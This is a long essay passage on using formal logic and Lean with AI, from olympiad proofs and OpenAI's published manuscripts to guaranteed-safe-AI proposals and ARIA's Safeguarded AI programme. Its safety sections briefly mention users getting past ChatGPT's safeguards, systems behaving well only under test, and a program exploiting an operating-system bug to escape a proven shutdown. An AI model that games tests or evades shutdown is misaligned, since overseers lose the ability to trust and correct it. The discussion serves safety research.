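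AlphaProof combines this checker with a neural network. The network takes what remains to be proved and suggests a next step, Lean carries out the step and returns what is left, and a search explores the most promising lines. Whenever the search completes a proof, training makes the network more likely to suggest steps like those in it. No person has to grade the proofs, so the system can train on as many problems as its makers can supply. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a version of Google's Gemini translated about a million problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, into Lean.

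Mistakes in those translations do little harm. If the translator writes "prime" where the original has "odd", AlphaProof gets a different problem but can still practise on it. For an especially hard problem, the system generates many variants and trains on those and the original until it finds a proof. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* claims that Lean's check completely eliminates hallucinations. That is fair for the proof, but the check doesn't cover the translation of the question.

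In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, and their combined score was enough for a silver medal. Experts had translated the problems into the formal language Lean by hand, and some solutions took days. A year later, systems that wrote their proofs in English had caught up.

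| System at the 2025 olympiad | Form of the proofs | Problems solved, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini Deep Think | English | 5 |
| An experimental OpenAI model | English | 5 |
| Aristotle, from the company Harmonic | Lean | 5 |
| Seed-Prover, from ByteDance | Lean | 4 by the deadline, 5 later |

Six problems are too few to show a small advantage, but Lean wasn't necessary for finding the answers. Without it, though, people had to check the proofs in full. The olympiad's own graders marked Google's, and former medallists marked OpenAI's. With a Lean proof, a person only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question.

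### Open problems

Graders become harder to find when the problems are new. In February 2026 OpenAI tried ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that without expert review it is hard to tell whether such answers are correct. In a second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

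*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of open problems posed by Paul Erdős. It needs no graders because it accepts only Lean proofs. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so a program can't just test an answer, as it could test a proposed prime factor. A model may also disprove a conjecture. An earlier formal search tried all 353 Erdős problems available in Lean at the time and resolved nine.

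Another group used AI to screen 700 supposedly open problems in ordinary language, with experts judging the results, and reported 13 successes. The success rates are 2.5% for the formal search and 1.9% for this one, but they aren't comparable. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the 13 include problems already solved in the literature.

The two approaches also work well together. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes what it calls the first recognised Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously, with no earlier solution found. In January 2026, Aristotle used a response from GPT-5.2 Pro, a general language model, to produce a Lean proof. A mathematician ran Aristotle again to simplify the proof, and a paper then explained the result in ordinary mathematics.

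OpenAI's model worked in a similar order on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that it took about 88 hours to develop a solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Most of the time went into finding the argument, but the check is the main reason mathematicians took the result seriously.

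### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI published only what it considered significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so 372 in 4,000 is not the model's success rate.

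Fewer than half of the main results have Lean proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share at about 42%, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says about a third of the results came with formal proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that OpenAI released about half without full verification. The three figures may measure different things.

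OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs. Lean catches this kind of error, since a step that works with a plus sign usually fails with a minus. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told reporters that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

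Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expected some errors, possibly serious. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he worried mainly about the proofs without Lean verification.

Asking another language model to judge a result is a poor substitute for a formal check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the papers and being told that at least one of the high-profile results was "a serious hallucination". Neither model's output settles whether the result is true, but a Lean proof of the right statement would.

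But Lean doesn't show whether a result is new, important or understandable. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Another mathematician couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis. Under the hypothesis, the time a program needs to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions grows exponentially with the number of values in the worst case. A faster method would matter to anyone who uses a logical solver, though it could still be far too slow for large problems. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI released the argument with a Lean version, and that three specialists, two of whom helped propose the hypothesis in 1999, would still examine it.

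### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

In November 2025, Harmonic's AI Aristotle proved a formal statement of Erdős problem 124 in Lean. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal, Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was correct. His caution was justified, because Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out an important condition in two of them. Without that condition, the problem follows from a known result. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* says that Aristotle solved this easier version, so its proof was valid but did not solve the problem Erdős had in mind.

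In that case the error came partly from the original wording, but more often it comes from the translator. *From 67% to 97%*, by the GitHub user igorrivin (2026), tested Aristotle on 823 problems from a classic collection. Aristotle produced a complete, verified proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of the formal statements matched the original problems. The test is self-published, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the gap is large enough to matter.

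Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how Lean can accept a faulty translation. Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers, then defines *r* as 1/(*n* + 1) and says that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. No such *n* exists, because *x* = *n*, *y* = 0 is always a solution, so *r* is undefined too. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. The translation therefore sets *n* to 0 and *r* to 1, and Lean confirms that 4 = 1 + 2 + 1.

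Bastounis and colleagues use results about equations that no program can solve in general to prove that no AI system can always tell whether such a definition makes sense. They conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. This limit is less serious than it sounds, because human mathematicians can't always tell either, and a translator can require a proof that *n* exists and, if it doesn't find one, stop and report that it can't tell.

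The number of statements that people have to check makes a bigger practical difference. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. For one of them, it said it had formalised 56% of the target statements, but a Lean user who looked couldn't find one without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations kept the original meaning.

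Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced that September, has 13 million lines, yet experts accepted it. The theorem fits on one line: if *n* is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Readers need to check only that line and the definitions it uses, because the kernel checks the rest. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that takes its target statements from a separate file before it formalises a paper. For two papers on Erdős problems, it wrote about 27,000 lines of Lean to prove seven theorems, so a reader has seven statements to check carefully.

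Formalising large proofs has also exposed errors in published work. Quanta Magazine reports that the company Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that spans tens of thousands of pages.

Readers also have to trust Lean. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a very short "proof" of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Such bugs are probably much rarer than faulty translations.

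### A different proof from the one on paper

Even when a claim is formalized correctly and Lean accepts a proof of it, the original written proof may be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a mistaken proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might think the written proof was correct too.

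They found similar differences in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. One step in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to some order *m* using another function's derivatives up to order *m* + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order *m* + 5, so it proves something weaker. At another step, the Lean version has a different estimate and proves it by a different method.

OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The paper and the code would then reach the same answer by different steps, like the two formulas for XOR. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code contains a solution. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who uses the paper's estimate with *m* + 4 is relying on something that Lean never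 checked.

### Puzzles in words

In 2023 Liangming Pan and others introduced Logic-LM, which pairs a language model with a solver for logic puzzles. The model rewrites a puzzle as formal statements, and the solver works out the answer. If the solver returns an error message, the model uses it to revise the statements. On five sets of problems, this did 18.4% better on average than letting the model reason in words. The error messages help fix statements that break the rules of the formal language, but a well-formed statement that misrepresents the puzzle produces no message.

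The same year, Theo Olausson and others built LINC, in which a model translates each problem into logic several times, a theorem prover answers each version, and the most common answer is used. With GPT-4, LINC scored 26 percentage points higher than reasoning in words on ProofWriter, a set of problems in simple, computer-generated English. The two methods did about equally well on FOLIO, which people wrote in more natural English. Natural sentences leave more unsaid, so a literal translation can omit something the proof needs.

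In 2025 Zhiyuan He and Dingmin Wang found that GPT-4o did better without a solver on short chains of deduction, but that a solver helped a great deal with puzzles that require trying many possibilities and backtracking. With an example to imitate, the much weaker model CodeLlama-13B could write formal versions of hard zebra puzzles well enough to beat GPT-4o. These puzzles give a list of clues from which to work out who lives in which house and other details, such as what they drink. With five houses and five kinds of detail, there are 120⁵ arrangements, about 25 billion. A solver can rule out most of them in large groups, while a model that reasons in words has to keep track of everything it has tried.

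Bill Yuchen Lin and others found the same year that even reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, became much less accurate as such puzzles grew. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones can often write and run a search program themselves, so the results are better evidence about which puzzles suit a solver than about how much a current model needs one. The results also support Belle and Marcus's claim that solvers are unavoidable only for puzzles that require a large search.

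### Towers and kitchens

A robot that plans faces a similar search and must also move objects without dropping them. In 2026 Timothy Duggan and others at Tufts University compared two approaches on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a tower of blocks one at a time and may never put a larger block on a smaller one. One approach combined a symbolic planner with learned control of the robot arm. The other used vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn images and instructions directly into movements. All the tests took place in simulation.

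With three blocks, the system with the planner succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best alternative. With four blocks, an arrangement new to the systems, it succeeded 78% of the time, while the alternatives never succeeded.

Part of that gap comes from the length of the task. Moving a tower of three blocks takes at least seven moves. If each move were equally likely to work, a robot that finished 34% of the time would get about 86% of its moves right, and one that finished 95% of the time would get about 99% right. A tower of four takes at least 15 moves, so the less reliable robot would finish about one time in ten. The rivals never finished the four-block tower, which suggests they also had trouble with the new arrangement itself.

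The planner also had the advantage of working from a description that lists facts such as On(small, large), the conditions for each action and the facts that the action changes. Such a description, however the system obtained it, prevents the planner from proposing to put a large block on a small one. A network that turns images into movements has no such guarantee. The Tufts experiment compared complete systems, so it doesn't show how much the planner's search, the description and the control of the arm each contributed to the difference. It does show that exact rules carry over to a taller tower, as we would expect from Saba's argument about addition.

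In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), an image-reading model first collects the few facts that a household task depends on, such as where a cup is, and writes them as a formal planning problem. A symbolic search then finds the actions. Depending on the model, this succeeded 94.5% to 99.5% of the time in VirtualHome and 90.3% to 97.8% in ALFWorld, both simulated homes. The method did much better than models that chose actions directly from images or reasoned freely in words, and a small model with the planner was more reliable than a much larger one without it.

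But the larger model had to infer what each action does, while the planner had a formal description of it. A fairer comparison would give both systems the same description, in formal language for the planner and in English for the model. Until someone tries that, the results are strong evidence for dividing the work between perception and search, but weaker evidence for formal logic itself. Planners are also better suited to tidy simulated kitchens than to real ones, where a cup may be half hidden or a drawer may stick.

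### Checking answers against a policy

A company can lose money when its chatbot misstates its policies. Amazon's cloud business sells Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's answers with a formal version of a policy. A language model first translates the policy document into variables and logical rules, which a person can read and correct. When the chatbot answers a customer, language models translate the question and answer into values for those variables, and a solver determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or does neither.

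Suppose a bank's policy says that applicants qualify for a loan if they have lived in the country for two years and earn at least €30,000. The service might write

```
if years ≥ 2 and income ≥ 30000, then qualifies
```

A chatbot then tells a woman who has lived there for three years and earns €25,000 that she qualifies. The solver finds no contradiction, because the rule doesn't cover people who earn less than €30,000. The bank almost certainly meant "only if" as well. Once somebody adds that, the solver reports the answer is wrong. Omitting "only if" is the same kind of mistake as writing a Lean statement that doesn't mean what its author intended.

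Sam Bayless and others at Amazon reported in 2025 that their method was more than 99% sound in Amazon's own tests, meaning it almost never declared an invalid answer valid. The method translates each answer several times and checks whether the translations agree, but this can't catch a misreading that all of them share. Checking this way makes sense when a wrong approval would be harmful. However, even a system that approved nothing would be perfectly sound, because soundness doesn't measure how many correct answers a system fails to confirm.

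The policy service comes closest of these uses of logic to the store McCarthy wanted, because its rules stay in place between questions and people can read and change them. But the rules cover only what the bank can state exactly. If the policy makes an exception for "serious hardship", a person or a language model still has to decide whether a customer's situation counts, and the solver uses that decision without checking it.

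The solver also writes none of the chatbot's answers, so in this field logic is used only for checking. In planning and large puzzles, logic finds the answer if something else supplies the right description of the problem. In mathematics, logic is used both to find proofs and to check them, because AlphaProof learns to find proofs from the same check that confirms them. But systems working in English did as well as those using Lean at the 2025 olympiad, so in mathematics logic now looks more valuable for checking proofs than for finding them.

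## Whether safety guarantees need formal knowledge

A bank can use Amazon's policy checks to confirm that a chatbot's answer follows from the bank's rules, but not to predict what will happen when a customer acts on the answer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for developers to give guarantees about such effects. The paper, whose 17 authors include Bengio, argues that safety-critical AI should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that testing alone can't show that it does.

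If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But that estimate assumes road conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. OpenAI spent months testing ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A system that can recognise a test might also behave well only during tests.

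### A robot arm that always stops in time

The alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose a neural network controls a robot arm in a factory, and the specification is that the moving arm must never touch a person. In the world model, people move at up to 2 metres per second, the arm moves at up to 1 metre per second, and the arm takes half a second to stop. An ordinary program measures the distance between the arm and the person, and brakes the arm before that distance falls to 1.5 metres. Since the arm and the person approach each other at no more than 3 metres per second, they get at most 1.5 metres closer before the arm stops.

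This proof covers every movement the network could output, even if nobody understands why the network outputs it. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a guarantee for a system that remains uninterpretable. Their approach therefore requires formal knowledge about the arm and the people near it, but the network's own knowledge can stay in its weights.

For people and other complex systems, Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that the world model allow a set of possible behaviours and that the proof hold for all of them. The model therefore doesn't predict where anyone will walk.

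"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the options for each part of a safety guarantee by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The scale runs from 0 to 5 for world models, 0 to 7 for specifications and 0 to 10 for verifiers.

| Part | Lowest level | Some levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | No model | 1: a trained black-box simulator. 2: a learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made. 3: causal models that experts have fully audited. 4: models proved consistent with the laws of physics | The specification holds in every possible world, so no model is necessary |
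| Specification | None | 2: English, interpreted by a black-box AI. 4: logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts. 5: parts written by AI and audited by people | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | 2: a standard set of tests. 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever. 8: a search that shows how much it has left to cover. 9: a proven upper limit on the probability of failure | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

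"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 as giving strong guarantees. It is more flexible about the world model and the safety specification. One of its suggestions for world models is to have language models write probabilistic programs, as in the work of Wong and colleagues on canoe races. Tenenbaum is an author of both papers.

Learned components limit what a safety proof guarantees. If a factory uses a neural network to recognise people, the proof shows only that the moving robot arm never touches anything the network classifies as a person. If the network mistakes a crouching worker for a crate, the arm could hit her without violating the formal specification.

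### Running only the extracted code

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro proposed a stricter plan in 2023, in which the network itself never controls anything. As *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023) describes it, a network learns a task, and a second AI system, which Tegmark calls an AI neuroscientist, converts what the network learned into ordinary code. An AI system also writes a proof that the code meets a specification written by people. If a small proof checker accepts the proof, people run the code instead of the network.

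Nobody would have to trust either AI system, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark compares this to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognize. He says 350 lines of Python are enough for a proof checker.

His example is a Python program for binary addition that an early form of MIPS extracted from a network. His team then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers that weren't in the training data.

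In *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, Mayer (2023) asks how anyone could prove that a program adds correctly without already knowing how to add, or at least which properties addition must have. For addition, the specification is easy to write. It can state that the output represents the sum of the numbers the inputs represent, so in binary, 101 and 1 must give 110, because 5 + 1 = 6. Mayer himself expects specifications to be shorter than programs on average. For example, "The output contains the same items as the input, in alphabetical order" describes every correct sorting program, whatever its method.

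Many useful skills have no formal description. An engineer could prove that a program extracted from AlphaZero makes only legal moves, but she probably couldn't prove that it plays well. For a program that recognises chairs, she couldn't even write down what she wanted to prove. Proving properties of extracted programs works best for tasks where people can already define a right answer, which are also the tasks that least need a neural network.

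### Can smarter networks export more of what they know?

In a later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. He points out that people can write a modest fraction of what they know as programs, while cats can't write programs at all. If Bengio found a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write a program for it, which they would then check, rather than ask him to steer the rocket himself.

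Rockets are a favourable example because physicists can write down the equations of their motion. Surgeons are highly intelligent too, but their textbooks can't replace them in the operating room. Two steps from cats to people also don't establish a trend, especially since people, unlike cats, have language and a long written culture.

Tegmark supports his optimism with figures for what he calls vericoding, in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI system writes both the program and the proof. His team's success rates were 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. When people supplied the program and AI only had to find the proof, the rate was 96%, up from 68% a year earlier. These are impressive results for writing verified software, but they don't measure how well knowledge can be extracted from a model's weights, because a model can write a correct sorting program without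 revealing how its own weights sort a list.

Researchers could test the conjecture by training models of increasing ability on an invented game. Each model would write a program for playing the game, and the program would play without the model. If random play scores 0, a model scores 80 and its program scores 20, the program has a quarter of the model's skill. If the conjecture is right, this fraction will rise as the models improve. Training some models on a slightly different version of the game would show whether the programs reflect what each model learned or only its general skill at programming.

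The fraction could stay the same even as the programs get better, because a more intelligent model also has more to export. It might also be easier for a strong model to convert a weaker one than to convert itself. That would help developers audit old models, but their audits would always be one generation behind.

Tegmark also expects that most of a large model's parameters store facts, so that engineers could move the facts into a database and verify only the much smaller part that contains algorithms. The limited memory language models show that moving facts out is partly feasible, although some stayed in the weights. But perception may not fit either category. A network's knowledge of what a tree stump looks like isn't a list of facts, and nobody has found a short algorithm for recognizing one.

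### Probabilities for explicit statements

Bengio's own proposal, Scientist AI, would explain the world without acting in it. As he and others described it in 2025, one part of the system proposes theories that account for the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. That year Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. One use would be as a guardrail. Before another AI system acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of the statement "this action will cause serious harm", and the guardrail would block the action if the probability was too high.

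The estimate should take several theories into account. Suppose the data give theory A a probability of 70%, B 25% and C 5%, and they put the risk of harm from an action at 0.1%, 1% and 40%. The overall risk is

0.70 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 2.3%

A system that used only the most probable theory would report 0.1%. Most of the danger comes from a theory that is probably false.

Considering every possible theory would take far too much computation. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how a neural network could learn to sample theories roughly in proportion to their probability given the data. More training would make the sampling more accurate. They place this approach at level 2 for world models, or level 4 if the model passes further checks. To keep the theories readable, they suggest favouring those that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little error.

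Scientist AI is something of a compromise between logical and learned knowledge. Its statements and their probabilities are explicit, but the knowledge that produces the probabilities is in a network's weights. People could check the probabilities of ordinary predictions against events. If harm follows about 2% of the actions that the system rates at a 2% risk, its estimates are well calibrated. Catastrophes are too rare for this kind of check.

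Translating a learned representation into language and back is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since Anthropic's natural language autoencoders kept making false claims even as their reconstructions improved. The words have to mean what people think they mean. A system might give a high probability to "the diamond is on the pedestal" because it has learned when people would say so, rather than when it is true. Bengio wants the system to treat a written claim as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as a fact. This would help it distinguish what is true from what people believe, but wouldn't guarantee that the probability it gives a sentence reflects whether the sentence is true rather than whether people believe it.

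### Proofs about the network itself

A proof can also be directly about a trained network, rather than a program extracted from it. In 2024 Jason Gross and others proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest number in a short list. For lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, a computer can find the exact accuracy by running the network on all 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible lists. But each extra number in the list makes this proof 64 times as long.

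A shorter proof needs some understanding of how the network works. These networks attend mostly to the largest number in the list and copy it to the output. So the proof can establish how strongly the network attends to larger numbers over smaller ones and how reliably it copies each number, without running the network on every list. The proof has to use a worst-case estimate for whatever doesn't fit this explanation.

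Suppose copying the largest number gives the right answer a lead of 10 points, and each of the other three numbers can reduce that lead by at most 2. The lead is then at least 4, so the network must be right. If each could reduce it by 4, the lead could fall to −2, and the proof couldn't guarantee the right answer for that list. The network might still get it right, but shorter proofs tend to guarantee less because they add up worst cases that may never occur together.

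Gross and others tried 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. This makes a compact proof a useful test of an explanation. Friedman and colleagues found that a simplified version of a network sometimes looked more reliable than the original. A compact proof can't overstate a network's reliability in this way, because it has to account for everything the explanation leaves out.

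Structureless errors, which Gross and others describe as small departures from the neat mechanism that follow no pattern, are the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks. A short proof has to assume the worst about each error, and these assumptions add up. Later studies have extended the approach, but not to anything like a language model. Chun Hei Yip and others found a compact way to bound one of the layers that make such proofs difficult, in a network that adds numbers and keeps the remainder after division. Wilson Wu and others studied networks that combine rearrangements of five objects, and their proof ran about three times as fast as checking every case.

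"Output the largest number" is also an unusually easy specification because it concerns only inputs and outputs, so it needs no world model. Even a perfect account of a language model's weights wouldn't show whether following the model's advice would hurt someone.

### When the world differs from the model

If someone runs towards the robot arm at 3 metres per second, they get up to 2 metres closer before it stops, and the arm may hit them. The proof is still valid, but one of its premises is false. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that the same problem affects every attempt to prove that an AI system is safe in the physical world. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and only measurement can show how well the symbols match the world.

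He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that software bugs wouldn't make the rover fail. The proof didn't cover the landing or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis computer and software errors account for only about 20% of the risk.

Mayer makes a similar point about a program that provably shuts down within a day. If the program can exploit a bug in the operating system to rewrite itself, and the proof doesn't model the operating system, the program may keep running.

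Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can include uncertainty about the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. If a system provably satisfies its specification for *n* steps in the model, it does so in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Over 1,000 steps, this is about 37% if ε = 0.001 and 99.9% if ε = 0.000001. Small errors in the model can therefore greatly weaken a guarantee that covers many steps, and ε has to be estimated from observation or expert judgement. The guarantee is still more informative than a claim that the system is safe, because an inspector can ask where the value of ε came from.

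They also argue that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. That seems right, and it is a good reason to write the assumptions down. But writing down a weak assumption doesn't make it stronger, and calling the result a proof may give people too much confidence in it.

Another reply is that an AI system powerful enough to endanger humanity must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But such a system needs to predict only the consequences of the plan it chooses, while a guarantee has to cover every plan it might choose. The system's world model could also consist of weights that nobody can use in a proof.

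Dickson doubts that anyone could prove a DNA sequence harmless. He thinks a precise prediction would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022, leading researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A reader of his post objects that proponents want something narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. An engineer could state that requirement as a list of forbidden sequences, but the list would omit dangerous sequences nobody has discovered. However, Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI system that verifies whether the risk from any given sequence is below some limit, and Dickson's objection applies fully to that system.

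Dickson points out that even a correct proof about a machine may not describe the one a buyer receives. The factory might have changed a component or added a back door. A user of a chatbot on somebody else's server has no simple way to find out which program is answering. Tegmark and Omohundro propose building up from sensors and chips that provably reveal tampering. This would help, but inspectors would still have to confirm that each chip matches its design.

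Dickson also thinks AI will help too late. Human experts have spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain scanning without producing models good enough for these proofs, so he doubts that even many AI systems with human-level skills would produce them soon. Progress in finding proofs has been very fast since 2024, as the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem showed, but this is much weaker evidence about modelling, because modelling depends on measurement.

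### Specifications nobody can read

An AI system could write a specification that people can't write themselves, but people might be unable to read it. A colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of about three million numbers, and the best definition anyone has of which pictures show a person is a trained network. A formula for that network would be as hard to read as its weights. A verifier could prove that another system conforms to the formula, but nobody could tell whether the formula meant "person".

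Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two good ways to reduce this problem. First, engineers can choose a cautious specification that is sufficient for safety without being necessary. The factory, for instance, could require the arm to stop for any object larger than a football. It wouldn't need to define a person, although the arm would also stop for every passing trolley. Second, engineers can specify what the whole system must do rather than what each component must do. "The car must not hit anything" is easier to formalise than the correct classification of every object in a camera image.

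Neither works as well for a chatbot that must avoid harmful advice, because harm depends on who reads the advice and what they do with it. A chatbot that said nothing about medicine would be easier to specify but much less useful. *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly objects that verified tools would be uncompetitive as replacements for general AI. Even if the tools were safer, a company that used only them might lose its customers to one that didn't.

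### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical test of these ideas is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple started it to build a gatekeeper, an AI system that would let another AI act only if the action came with a mathematical guarantee. He hoped to demonstrate it on problems such as balancing an electricity grid, and to persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only in this way.

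The programme has since cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as programme director, published a new plan in May 2026. She adds in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

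In practice, this means building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and verify software, and applying them first to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £22 million for eight projects, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. The programme will end in 2027.

ARIA gave up the gatekeeper before anyone had properly tried it, so these changes don't show that it was impossible. But the new plan moves the work to where formal specifications are easiest to write. A firewall has to handle packets of data according to fixed rules, so its designers don't need a theory of human wellbeing. An earlier American programme had already shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks, including on a helicopter with people on board. It lacked a way to write the proofs without so much effort, and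 AI may now provide one.

Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions. Part of the money therefore goes to tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. ARIA also requires its security teams to state what they assume about attackers, and pays a separate team to attack each verified component. A successful attack could reveal a false assumption about the hardware or what attackers can do, even if the proof was valid.
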